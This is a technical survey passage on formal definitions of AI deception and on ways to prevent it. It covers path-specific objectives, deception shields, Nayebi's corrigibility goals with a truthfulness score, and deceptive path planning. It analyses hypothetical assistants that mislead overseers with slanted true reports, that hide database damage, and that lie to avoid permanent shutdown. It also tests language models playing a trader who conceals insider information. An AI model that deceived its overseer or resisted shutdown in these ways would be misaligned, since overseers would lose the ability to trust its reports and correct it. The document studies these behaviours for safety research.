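Under this wording, the assistant that writes one-line reports to save effort is deceptive, even though it doesn't care what the overseer concludes. The three conditions would not count it as deceptive. Leaving out intention therefore extends the definition to side effects that the agent foresees but doesn't want.

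The paper doesn't seem to mean this, because the list below the definition requires the algorithm's outputs to influence the target intentionally. The paper assesses intention at the level of design, so an outcome is intended if it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This suits a game character built to mislead, but it is less useful for an agent that learns to mislead during training without being designed to.

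In the same list, the explanation of the third condition adds that the algorithm would behave differently if the claim were true. Taken literally, this exempts both the bluffing agent in the war game, which would also defend if it were strong, and the assistant that reports "intact" every morning. The version that Sahbane and colleagues restate covers both, because it requires only that the agent not believe the claim.

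### Training an agent to ignore its influence

One way to enforce the definition is to remove the agent's reason to influence the target. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents a method for parts of the world it calls *delicate*, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to do harm by deliberately changing. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The designer trains the agent as if its actions couldn't change those beliefs, rather than trying to reward the right ones.

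A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate part. For each action, the designer calculates the payoff with the delicate part set to the value it would have had under a default action. The agent then gains nothing in training by changing that part.

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes and earns 10. They treat the person's position as delicate and calculate every payoff as if the person stayed on the path. Pushing then has no benefit, and the agent takes the long path.

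If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. An assistant trained this way could likewise exploit a mistake its overseer made on her own.

The method also does not prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated recommender system whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in those preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Some drift remained, however, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. An overseer's beliefs may not be stable in this sense. For example, the SmartVault agent has no incentive to influence the human's guess but still leaves her ignorant.

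In the war game, Sahbane and colleagues cut the arrow from the agent's action to the target's decision, replace that decision with a fixed pattern of attacks, and train the agent in this altered game. The agent's action now affects only whether it gets the extra 1 for doing what its type prefers. An honest policy always gets this payoff, while a policy of always defending gets it 90% of the time, so the agent learns to be honest.

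This works because strong and weak agents happen to prefer different actions. If a weak agent also preferred defending, the trained agent would defend in both cases and the target would be as badly informed as before. The definition wouldn't count this as deception, because the agent would still defend if the target were certain not to attack.

Their second game shows the method's main drawback. The target bets on a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The agent sees the number and sends a report, which the target follows. The agent earns something whenever the bet is right, but one time in ten it earns more if the target bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. For illustration, suppose the right bet earns the agent 1 and this wrong bet earns it 2.

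The agent then earns 1 on average by reporting honestly and 1.1 by lying on the profitable occasions. The target still does best to follow the reports, because they are right nine times in ten. If the designer cuts the arrow from the report to the bet, no report affects the agent's payoff in training, so the agent learns nothing about what to report. If it ended up sending numbers at random, the target would be right a third of the time and the agent would earn 0.4.

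Sahbane and colleagues point out that an agent with this objective won't try to persuade, teach or coordinate with a human either. The database assistant would have the same problem, since its reports affect its payoff only through the overseer's decision. It would have no reason to lie or to be accurate, so the designer would have to reward accuracy separately.

A more selective cut can sometimes preserve useful influence. In the recommender example, Farquhar and colleagues left the system free to win users' loyalty while removing its incentive to change their tastes. Such a cut doesn't work for the database assistant, because true and false reports reach the overseer along the same arrow.

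The designer also needs to estimate what the delicate part would have been without the agent's influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy default policy. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or keep it fixed. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't identify the effects the method needs, so the designer has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues add that psychological states such as beliefs can be hard to observe, and that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

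### Checking each policy before the agent adopts it

*Shielding* lets the agent keep its influence but blocks unsafe uses of it. A shield monitors a learning system and replaces unsafe choices with safe ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews shielding as a way to make such systems provably safe. Sahbane and colleagues shield whole policies during training, using the definition of deception as the safety rule.

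The deception check takes a proposed policy, a reference policy, the target's policy and a claim. For each setting, it determines whether the agent intends to cause the target's decision, whether the agent and the target believe the claim, and whether the claim is true. It rejects the proposed policy as soon as one setting meets all the conditions for deception, and approves it only after checking every setting and finding none that does. The war game has two settings, and the policy of always defending fails the check in the one where the agent is weak.

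Training starts from a policy the designer knows to be safe. The check compares each policy the learner proposes with the current one. If the proposal passes, it replaces the current policy. Otherwise the agent keeps the last safe policy. In both games, this procedure found the best honest policy. The table combines the paper's results with the payoffs calculated above, including the illustrative ones for the betting game.

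| Training | War game | Betting game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no restriction | 2.9, deceptive | 1.1, deceptive |
| path-specific objective | 2.8, honest | 0.4, uninformative |
| shielding | 2.8, honest | 1.0, honest |

Sahbane and colleagues conclude that shielding tends to achieve higher reward than a path-specific objective. This is plausible whenever an agent has to inform someone in order to do its job, but their evidence is a single game that they built to show the difference.

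The algorithm as printed calculates the optimal policy in every round. That policy is deceptive in both games, so an exact planner would keep proposing it and never leave its starting policy. The learner can improve only if its proposals vary, as they presumably did in the experiments, where it learned from random play.

The choice of starting policy also matters more than the paper suggests. Suppose the designer of the war game starts with a policy of always retreating, and the learner proposes always defending. Even if the target never attacked, retreating would earn only 2.1, because strong agents dislike it, while defending earns 2.9. A guarantee of no attack therefore wouldn't make retreating as good for the agent as defending. If the check guarantees only the target's decision, as in the paper's worked example, it finds no intent to prevent an attack, and the bluff passes. The same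 bluff would fail if the reference were the honest policy. A designer should therefore compare every proposal with an honest policy as well as with the current one.

Each check covers only one claim. A shield that checks whether the overseer falsely believes the records are intact would allow an assistant to hide a leaked password. Training favors the highest-reward policy that passes the check, so it may also produce a policy that exploits a gap in the definition, such as by giving the slanted report that leads to a quick inspection.

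Sahbane and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and list several limits. Their games last one step and are simple enough to solve by hand. They also hold the target's policy fixed, and justify this by making opportunities for profitable deception rare enough that the target does best to keep trusting the agent. In the war game, this means that at most half the agents can be weak. A real overseer might respond differently as the agent changes, and a policy that passed against her old responses could fail against the new ones.

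The method also needs a safe policy to start from, and Sahbane and colleagues don't know how reliably it would find good safe policies in other problems. Trying every setting might become intractable in larger problems, so they suggest sampling, which would remove the guarantee that the check finds every deception. For example, a policy that deceives in one of 10,000 equally likely settings has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests.

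### Reading beliefs and intentions off language models

The deception check infers intention from payoffs. This is reasonable for a learner that chooses policies by their payoffs, but a language model may produce a profitable falsehood for other reasons. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* measured which answer two models gave the higher probability before random sampling selected one. Where sampling could select the false answer, about one answer in five was false, including some for which the model had given the true answer the higher probability. A check based only on the answer and the payoff could misclassify such a sampling accident as deception.

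The same paper tested whether the models' preferences depend on the chance to mislead someone. The model plays a trader who has used secret information and is asked whether it had received any. Depending on the version, the trader's manager either already knows the answer or knows only what the trader reports. When she didn't already know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma 4 26B and 13 points higher for Qwen 3.6 27B.

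This suggests that the models weren't just making random errors, but the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen on positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 on negatively framed ones. The experiment also resembles the test of intention but differs from it, because it changed what the manager knew instead of guaranteeing her decision.

A model's assigned goal isn't a reliable guide to its intention either. In an exploratory comparison, telling the trader to maximize returns made both models favor concealment more, even when concealment would lose the gains. An auditor who assumed the models were pursuing the stated goal would have expected the instruction to make them favor concealment less in that case.

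Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why it is hard to infer a language model's beliefs from its behavior. An observer can usually assume that an animal has goals such as finding food or escaping danger, and infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs, so several combinations of goals and beliefs may fit the same behavior. Changing the prompt to see whether the model acts differently may not resolve this, because the new prompt may itself change the model's beliefs or lead it to play a role.

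The behavioral test of intention also can't distinguish strategic deception from a learned habit. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a dog may whine at the door because it has learned that this gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. If it stops whining once the door is open, then under the test it intended to get outside, whether or not it was trying to fool anyone. Smith and colleagues need this distinction because they want to detect strategic deception. A designer who only wants to stop an assistant from misleading its overseer could reasonably prohibit both.

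Agents that act provide better evidence of belief than models that only converse, because their actions can contradict their statements. If the database assistant reports "intact" but avoids the damaged table in its own work, it acts as if it had seen the damage. Smith and colleagues suggest studying such agents, but warn that apparent deception in realistic settings can be at least as hard to classify because it has more possible explanations.

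## A constraint that every statement be true

Most of the definitions so far depend on what the overseer believes, what she would have done, or what the agent is trying to achieve, all of which are hard to establish. A simpler rule compares the agent's statements with the facts. Nayebi includes such a rule in a design for corrigible agents, where truthfulness ranks third among five goals.

### Five ranked goals

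A corrigible agent lets its overseers correct it or shut it down. It neither prevents shutdown nor tries to cause it, and any agents it creates must also accept shutdown. Otherwise, it carries out its task.

These conditions come from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues and don't mention honesty. Nayebi adds truthfulness partly because an agent could otherwise use false statements to talk its overseer into pressing the off switch. The setting is the off-switch game with partial observation, except that the assistant can now send messages. Its goals, in order of priority, are:

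1. deference, which scores +1 if the assistant waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off;
2. switch access, which scores 0 if the assistant leaves the off switch as likely to work as before, and as little as −1 if it doesn't;
3. truthfulness;
4. low impact, which scores 0 if a list of other goals remains as achievable as if the assistant had done nothing, and as little as −1 if it doesn't;
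5. task reward, which lies between −B and B.

A message's truth set contains every combination of the actual state S and the agent's observation O that makes the message true. For example, the truth set of "the records are intact" contains every combination in which the records are intact, whatever the checking tool showed. The truth set of "my tool showed no damage" contains every combination in which the tool showed no damage, even if the records are damaged.

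True(m, S, O) = 1 if (S, O) is in the truth set of message m, and 0 otherwise

Truthfulness = +1 if every message is true, and −1 otherwise

The messages come from a finite language that describes only the state and the observation, so a promise to stop after the next step is neither true nor false unless the designer includes the assistant's plans in the state.

### Weights that make a lie too expensive

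The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights w₁ to w₅ in descending order. A lie lowers the truthfulness score by 2. At most, it can raise the impact score by 1 and the task reward by 2B. An assistant that knows the facts therefore never gains by lying if

2w₃ > w₄ + 2B × w₅

Two similar conditions protect deference and low impact. If B is 1 and the impact score is always 0 or −1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet all three conditions. A lie then subtracts 8 from the weighted total and adds back at most 5.

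In the database example, suppose the assistant sees that the records are damaged. Its task reward is 1 if it continues and 0 if the overseer stops it. She lets it continue if it says "intact" or reports that all automatic checks passed. The table assumes that nothing on the designer's list of other goals is at stake, so the impact score is 0 throughout.

| Conduct | Deference | Switch access | Truthfulness | Task | Total |
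| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| waits, says "intact" | 7 | 0 | −4 | 1 | 4 |
| waits, says "damaged" | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| waits, says nothing | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| waits, truthfully says that all automatic checks passed | 7 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| disables the switch and goes on, says nothing | −7 | −5 | 4 | 1 | −7 |

The lie scores 7 less than honesty, but the misleading true report scores highest of all.

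Nayebi's single-step theorem states that, under the three weight conditions, every optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the switch working, sends only true messages and has no impact. Within those limits, such a policy earns as much task reward as possible.

A second theorem covers goals that the assistant has learned imperfectly. Suppose the learned total is never wrong by more than *e*, and the assistant's policy falls short of the best one by at most *d*. The probability that the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an impact is then at most *C* × (*d* + 4*e*), where *C* depends on the margin by which the weights meet the conditions. With the example weights, *C* is 7/3. If *d* and *e* are both 0.01, the bound is about 12% for any failure and 1.7% for lying alone.

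The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires the error to stay within a limit in every possible history. A truth checker that is accurate on average but fails on one unusual kind of damage wouldn't meet that requirement.

Nayebi motivates the separate goals with a proof that no agent maximizing a single reward can be corrigible in every environment. The proof relies on an action that permanently replaces the agent's reward with a larger constant. But a weighted sum of the goals is also a single reward, so an agent maximizing it would take this action too if it cared enough about the future. The problem doesn't arise in the positive theorems because their game doesn't include such an action.

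### Statements the assistant can't be sure of

The theorem's claim that all messages are true has a gap. The proof replaces every false message with a true one or with silence, and shows that the total score rises. But the assistant doesn't see the actual state, so it has to choose its message from its observation alone. If it stops saying "intact" after a good reading, it also loses the approvals it would have earned when the statement was true.

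Suppose damage occurs on one night in five and the checking tool is wrong one night in ten. When the tool shows no damage, the records are damaged 2.7% of the time. The expected penalty for saying "the records are intact" is then 0.027 × 8, or about 0.22. If the overseer lets the assistant continue only after this exact statement, the assistant gains 1 by making it. The optimal assistant therefore makes the statement and is wrong about one time in 37. With these weights, it would make any statement that was less than 12.5% likely to be false if that won the overseer's approval.

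An honest mistake about the records scores −1, the same as a lie. The assistant can avoid this risk by saying "my tool showed no damage", which is true whatever the state of the records. If the overseer responds to this statement as she would to a direct claim about the records, the assistant prefers to make this one. The rule therefore encourages the assistant to report its evidence, which is useful to an overseer who knows how reliable the tool is.

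One false statement makes the score −1 for the whole report. If each statement independently has a 1% chance of being false, the assistant will make at most 13 such statements to win an approval worth 1, because with a 14th the expected loss exceeds the gain. Once the assistant has made one false statement in a report, it also loses nothing by adding more. A designer could fix this second problem by scoring each statement separately.

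If the assistant's goals were ranked in strict priority order instead of weighted, it wouldn't accept even a one-in-a-million risk of a false statement to complete its task. A commenter on Nayebi's post about the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, generalizes this problem, arguing that an agent that maximizes expected scores in strict order will in practice consider only the first goal unless it is certain about everything that affects that goal.

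Nayebi replies that the first four goals each test a single step, and that the best action under them doesn't depend on predictions. This is a good answer for deference, since the assistant knows whether it is waiting, but it doesn't work for truthfulness, since the assistant is uncertain about the present state of the records.

### Silence and misleading truths

An empty set of messages contains no false ones, so silence scores +1. A proof in the paper's appendix treats a silent policy as a violation because it provides no truthful information, but the formula doesn't support this.

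The last step of the single-step proof shows why the assistant chooses the misleading report in the table. Among the true messages with the least impact, it sends the one that earns the most task reward, given how the overseer will respond. If the task reward were the company's real payoff, the assistant would lose 60 by continuing with damaged records and would have no reason to mislead the overseer. But Nayebi suggests an ordinary RLHF reward for the task, and Lang and colleagues' software example shows that such a reward can favor hiding failures.

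Neither of the two highest goals prevents the misleading report. The assistant waits for approval, and the switch still works, although the overseer sees no reason to use it.

In the workshop version of February 2026, Nayebi relies on the low-impact goal to block true statements that mislead the overseer into irreversible outcomes. This works if the designer's list includes what is at stake. Suppose the list includes the company's ability to restore its data, which the assistant would destroy by continuing with damaged records. The misleading report then loses 3 points and scores 9, less than honesty or silence. If continuing would cost the company only a day's sales, and the list doesn't include sales, the misleading report still scores highest.

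The low-impact goal can also encourage misleading reports. Suppose that the list includes the possibility of returning to the old version of the database, and that going on always removes it. Even on a good morning, approval then brings the assistant a penalty of 3 and a reward of only 1, so it does better if the overseer refuses. It could truthfully tell her that the checks skip one table, but omit that it has inspected that table and found it intact.

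The truthfulness score also does not cover misleading actions, such as discarding error messages from a log. Deference helps here because the assistant has to propose the action and wait. The overseer can then refuse, provided she understands what the proposed command does.

Nayebi proves that an agent with these goals benefits the human on average, or at least does no harm, if shutdown isn't harmful on average and the overseer is vigilant. A vigilant overseer stops the assistant whenever continuing has a lower expected value than stopping, given what she has seen and the assistant's policy. She would know that the assistant reports passed checks on both good and bad mornings, so the report couldn't systematically mislead her. The result therefore doesn't cover the trusting overseer in the table.

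### A rule that needs no model of the overseer

The best argument for the rule is that a designer can apply it without knowing what the overseer believes, what the agent intends, or what the overseer would have done had she known the truth. The score depends only on the messages, the actual state and the agent's observation. This avoids the errors that made some of the belief misalignment scores by Abdulhai and colleagues hard to trust. Nayebi also notes that the argument for the four safety goals doesn't depend on what each side can observe or how rationally the human responds.

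The rule also prohibits some conduct that other definitions allow. It prohibits false compliments, even if the listener enjoys them. It also prohibits an assistant from always swapping the words "damaged" and "intact", although this policy is truthful in the causal sense. A rule about literal truth better protects a new overseer or an outside auditor, who wouldn't know about the swap.

The designer still needs the truth sets and the actual state. In a test with planted damage, the designer has both. In ordinary use, someone has to decide which states make a sentence like "the records look fine" true, and then find out which state the records were in.

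The July 2025 version of the paper suggests scoring truthfulness by checking facts against retrieved documents, with tests in the style of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. Such tests wouldn't show whether a particular table was damaged last night. The February 2026 version omits this suggestion, and in it Nayebi says the results aren't a turn-key solution for current language models. Its abstract nevertheless makes a larger claim, describing the work as the first "complete formal solution" to corrigibility in the off-switch game, whereas the July abstract described it as the first "implementable framework" for corrigibility.

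The later version also corrects the goal of keeping the switch usable. The original defined the shutdown states to include whatever state follows the overseer's command to switch off, so even a disconnected switch counted as working and the goal had no effect. In the revised definition, the switch counts as working only if the agent is off afterwards.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows even malicious instructions. It describes designing agents that defer to legitimate authority while resisting misuse as an unsolved problem. Nayebi's deference score doesn't distinguish corrigible agents from submissive ones, since it rewards waiting for whoever controls the switch.

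*The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that Nayebi's approach has an advantage over the original off-switch game because it doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about human preferences. By contrast, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts a given goal into a corrigible one instead of ranking it below a fixed list of safety goals.

### Lying in order to stay on

Nayebi's multi-step theorem extends the game to many rounds and lets the agent create other agents, which inherit its goals. Truthfulness remains one of the five scores, and the theorem limits the probability of failures, including lies. But the definition of multi-step corrigibility doesn't include truthfulness, so an agent could meet it and still lie about the records. The definition requires only that the agent accept shutdown, not interfere with the switch or weaken oversight, create only corrigible agents, and otherwise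 pursue its task.

The agent now maximizes the sum of its scores over all rounds, with each round counting γ times as much as the one before. This gives it a new reason to lie. Suppose the records are damaged and the overseer will permanently shut the assistant down unless it says "intact". Lying scores 4 that morning and honesty scores 11, so the lie loses 7. If the assistant stays on and every later morning is good, it earns 12 each morning for waiting, telling the truth and doing its task. After a shutdown it earns at most 4 a morning, for silence. With γ at 0.9, the later mornings add 72 to the value of the lie. This outweighs the loss of 7, so the assistant lies to keep earning later rewards, including those for deference and honesty.

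The theorem rules this out by assuming that the safety margins exceed anything the future could offer. Nayebi says that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 in the best case, but this is too optimistic. Raising the weight on low impact or truthfulness also means raising the weights above it, and all of these weights add to the value of the future. The margin for low impact is at most w₄, while the theorem allows for future gains or losses of up to

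2γ/(1 − γ) × (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + B × w₅)

Since the first three weights are larger than w₄, the sum in brackets is more than four times w₄, so γ must be below 1/9. The condition that protects deference lowers this limit to 1/11. Clipping the task reward, a common way to limit future gains, doesn't raise the limit, because the safety weights alone produce it.

With γ this low, the bound on failures is of little use for long tasks. It multiplies the learning and planning errors by a sum that grows at least elevenfold with each round and exceeds 2.5 billion after ten rounds. The bound grows linearly with the size of the errors but exponentially with the number of rounds, so the claim in Nayebi's post that the failure probability grows linearly rather than exponentially holds only for the size of the errors.

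The multi-step guarantee of benefit to the human is weaker still. It requires the agent's worst expected task reward to be at least as high as the maximum possible reward, and even when the two are equal, the formula allows no error.

Nayebi's reply about single-step tests suggests a better design, in which the agent judges the first four goals only by the current round. Future rewards for deference and honesty would then give it no reason to lie. The designer would only have to make the safety weights large compared with all future task reward, which is possible for any γ below 1. The commenter accepts the formal argument but says the challenge is building an AI system this short-sighted about its safety goals.

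### What an auditor can verify

An attacker could replace the agent's goals, so Nayebi also asks whether an auditor can verify an arbitrary agent. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate multi-step corrigibility. The proof uses an agent, built from any given computer program, that does something catastrophic only if the program eventually finishes. An algorithm that could tell whether the agent ever misbehaves could also tell whether the program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves in general.

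Despite this result, a designer may still be able to prove that one particular agent, or every agent of a restricted kind, is safe. As stated, the result doesn't cover lying, because the definition of multi-step corrigibility omits truthfulness, but the same argument would work for an agent that lies when the program finishes.

Nayebi claims that checking becomes efficient if the auditor considers only a limited number of steps. The proposed test runs many simulations and adds noise to the results to protect privacy. The agent passes if the estimated share of runs with a violation is below a quarter. Nayebi claims this establishes whether the probability of a violation is zero, but an agent that breaks the rules in one run out of ten would usually pass. The test works if the agent and its environment are deterministic, because a violation then occurs in every run or in none. Otherwise, a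 lower threshold and more runs would detect rarer violations, but no number of runs without a violation can show that the probability is zero.

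## What each definition needs from the agent's model

Applying a rule that every statement must be true requires knowing what the statements mean and the actual state of the world. The other definitions have different requirements, most of them harder to meet. In the table, "model only" means that a definition uses the probabilities of the possible states and the consequences of each, but not the actual state.

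| Definition | True state | Target model | Target's payoff | Agent's own utility | Reference policy | Equilibrium | Meaning of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task regret | yes | beliefs and actions | yes | no | fixed: acting on the prior belief | no | from the target model |
| Belief misalignment | yes | beliefs | no | no | fixed: the prior belief | no | from the target model |
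| Deceptive inflation | yes | beliefs | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Observation interference | model only | what she can see | yes, shared | same as the target's | any action or policy with the same effects | no | no |
| Incentive to deceive | model only | best response | yes | yes | any other policy | yes | no |
| Intentional false belief | yes | her policy | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Literal truth | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

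The definition based on intentional false belief doesn't use the target's payoff directly. But it still requires specifying what she would do if she saw the truth, which is usually worked out from her payoff.

### What the agent has and what it lacks

An agent that plans in a POMDP already models its own utility, the effects of its actions and the probability of each state. It has no access to the true state, so a constraint in its planner can limit only the deception the agent expects to cause.

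The agent has to learn the target model and the target's payoff, usually from her decisions, and the two are hard to separate. Suppose the overseer switches off a silent assistant. She may think damage has a 20% probability and would mean a loss of 60, or a 30% probability and a loss of 30. Either combination explains her decision, but they lead to different amounts of task regret and inflation.

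Only the designer can set the reference policy, the meaning of messages and the list of facts that matter. The agent can't infer these choices from data about the overseer, because they determine what counts as deception. If the agent chose its own reference policy, it could choose silence, and then a lie that confirms a false belief would not count as deception. The agent can learn part of the equilibrium by watching how the overseer responds, but it can't learn this way how she would respond to a report it never sends.

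### Tracking the overseer's beliefs

Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, study an agent that chooses its actions partly for what they convey to an observer. The agent sees the full state and everything the observer sees, so it can calculate the observer's belief exactly. It has to plan over infinitely many state-belief pairs.

A simple target model keeps the number of reachable beliefs small. Suppose the assistant can report "intact", report "damaged" or say nothing in each hour of a 20-hour job. If the state of the records never changes, the naïve overseer's final belief depends only on the difference between the numbers of "damaged" and "intact" reports, so she can end with 41 possible beliefs. If the state can change between reports, their order matters too, and there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences.

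The communication POMDP of Abdulhai and colleagues is harder still, because the speaker also needs probabilities over the listener's possible beliefs. They suggest assuming a naïve listener. They accept that this model may be wrong, but argue that it can still support reasonable inferences.

Lepers and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of steps and an observer who uses Bayes' rule, deciding whether some policy reaches a given score is PSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input size. No known method solves all such problems quickly.

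Without a limit on the number of steps, even ordinary POMDPs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always tell whether some policy reaches a given threshold. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) uses this older result to prove that choosing the best observations for an agent is also undecidable. A designer looking for the best information to show an overseer may face a similar problem.

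Hiding or revealing a goal can be harder when the agent also controls what the observer sees. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) proves that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with input size. This result isn't directly comparable with the one by Lepers and colleagues, because the 2018 framework describes states with true-or-false variables, and thirty of these can describe over a billion states.

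These results concern the worst case, and approximations can work on small problems. Lepers and colleagues adapted a method that keeps upper and lower bounds on the best achievable score and explores where the gap between them matters most. In an ordinary POMDP, a bound for one belief also helps bound the score at nearby beliefs. This isn't reliable here because the best achievable score can jump when the observer's belief changes slightly. Their program therefore stores bounds for each pair separately, and they tested it on small mazes with a one-hour limit.

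In one maze, the agent earned a reward whenever an observer correctly predicted its next move. The agent stayed out of sight and kept trying to move down. The observer predicted this correctly every time, although she was wrong about where the agent was. Adding a penalty for each move made the agent finish its route. A constraint on beliefs could fail in the same way if it measured only how well the overseer predicts the assistant's next report, because she can correctly predict that the assistant will report "intact" every time and still be wrong about the records.

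### Settings and equilibria

The deception check by Sahbane and colleagues goes through every setting. Their war game has two settings and their betting game has six, but a job with 30 independent yes-or-no chance factors has over a billion. The test of intention can also require searching for a smallest set of settings in which to guarantee the outcome, and even six settings have 64 subsets. Sahbane and colleagues suggest random sampling and a compressed representation of the settings. Compression would save time but could merge a rare deceptive setting with harmless ones.

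The causal graph can reduce some of this work. Listing the probability of every combination of 30 yes-or-no variables takes over a billion numbers, but a graph in which each variable has at most three incoming arrows needs at most 240. Calculating the probability of an outcome from the graph can still be very hard, but it is fast when the graph is close to a tree. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) studies a related kind of graph, and its results also apply to causal games.

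Some definitions also need an equilibrium, which may not exist. In an example from Fox and colleagues, Bob chooses heads or tails in advance and must confirm his choice on the day of the game, by which time he has forgotten it. He loses if the two choices differ. If he can only randomize separately at each step, the game has no Nash equilibrium. It has one if he can randomize once at the start and commit to a complete plan. An assistant that starts each session with no memory might have the same problem, and the definition by incentive would then have no equilibrium to apply to.

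*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) relates finding equilibria in games with forgetful players to several complexity classes, from efficiently solvable problems to much harder ones.

There may also be too many equilibria. The database example with damage on one night in ten has two equilibria, depending on whether the overseer would heed a report of damage. Ten separate jobs of this kind have at least 1,024 combinations, and the assistant has an incentive to deceive in all but one of them.

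Finding the best pair of policies is harder than planning for one agent. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first published in 2000) shows that when two or more agents share a payoff but see different things, planning for a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Partially observable assistance games have this structure. But a designer can check whether one action interferes with the human's observations without finding the best pair of policies.

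### Formulas for what an observer will infer

Research on deceptive path planning has produced some of the most explicit target models. An agent travels to one of several possible goals while an observer tries to work out which one from the path so far. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, use this approximation of the observer's belief in goal G:

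P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V_G(current position) − V_G(start))

P(G) is the observer's prior belief that G is the agent's goal, and V_G measures how efficiently the agent can reach G from a given position. A goal therefore seems more likely to the observer as the agent gets closer to it. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu et al., 2026) describes a related formula that instead adds up how far each step fell short of the best step toward a goal.

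Suppose an agent starts 10 steps from each of two equally likely goals. After 6 steps, it is 4 steps from one and 8 from the other. If each step costs 1 without discounting and always has the intended result, and the observer expects the agent to take the shortest route, both formulas give the nearer goal a probability of 98%. They would give the same probability if the agent had headed for the other goal first and taken 20 steps to reach the same position, because the cost of the path so far is the same for both goals and cancels out. A person who remembered the detour would probably be less sure.

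With this simplification, planning takes much less computation. Because the belief in the first formula depends only on the current position, the planner doesn't have to track it separately. It can give each position a deception score and find the best policy by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a total under linear constraints.

Suttle and colleagues describe two such scores. For *exaggeration*, the agent minimizes a score equal to 1 plus the probability of the true goal minus that of the most likely decoy. For *ambiguity*, it minimizes the differences between the probabilities of all the goals. A designer could instead require the first score to stay at 1 or above, so that the true goal always looks at least as likely as any decoy.

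Most earlier work assumed that the observer only watches, but an overseer can also act on what she infers. In the model by Suttle and colleagues, the observer can remove parts of the map or increase the cost of routes. The agent chooses paths that give her little useful information for deciding which changes to make. Suttle and colleagues report lower path costs than older methods when the observer intervenes at a critical time. Like task regret, this approach measures the value of information by the decisions it leads to.

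### When the observer learns

All these formulas describe an observer that always interprets the path in the same way. Cao and colleagues tested an observer that learns, a small neural network first trained on honest paths. In each of 400 rounds, it sees roughly the first half of a path and predicts which of five goals the agent is heading for. It then learns the true goal, sees the complete path and updates itself. The agent sees only the observer's prediction after each round, not its internal belief.

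Fixed deceptive paths worked well at first but lost their effect as the observer learned. An agent that adjusted after each round did no better in the long run, because the observer had always learned something new by the time the agent responded. A third method also adjusted the agent's starting policy to anticipate how the observer would learn. It kept the probability the observer assigned to the true goal lowest throughout, but its paths were slightly longer. In a separate test, pirates used the observer's predictions to chase the agent. The capture rate rose with the observer's experience under every method, but it rose most slowly under the one that anticipated learning.

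A target model that was accurate on the first day can therefore be badly wrong later. In this experiment, the old model would have overstated how well the deception worked, which is the safer error for a constraint. But the observer learned the true goal after every round, and an overseer who never finds out which records were damaged has much less to learn from. Giving an agent a better target model also carries a risk, since predicting how the observer would learn helped the agent in this experiment keep deceiving it.

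### A target that notices something is wrong

An overseer may also reason about how the agent reasons about her. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) models this as a hierarchy in which a player at the lowest level only reacts, and each player above it models an opponent one level lower. Each additional level adds another planning problem that the agent must solve as part of its own.

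In the main example, a sender offers a receiver part of one unit of money in each of 12 rounds, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses. The receiver thinks the sender either makes random offers or wants to keep a certain minimum. Refusing low offers leads to better ones if the sender wants to keep a minimum, but is pointless if the offers are random.

A sender who reasons one level deeper exploits this by starting with a generous offer, which the receiver takes as a sign of a random sender, and then offering very little. Since a random sender is equally likely to make any offer, the low offers don't change the receiver's mind. The deceptive sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects. With 11 possible offers and two replies, the 12 rounds have about 13 quadrillion possible histories, so Alon and colleagues use random sampling to plan.

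The receiver then gets a way to detect that none of its models fits the sender. It compares the offers and its total earnings with simulations of the senders it knows about. If they look too unusual, it refuses every offer for the rest of the game, which hurts both players. This reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%, although the receiver still couldn't tell what the sender was doing.

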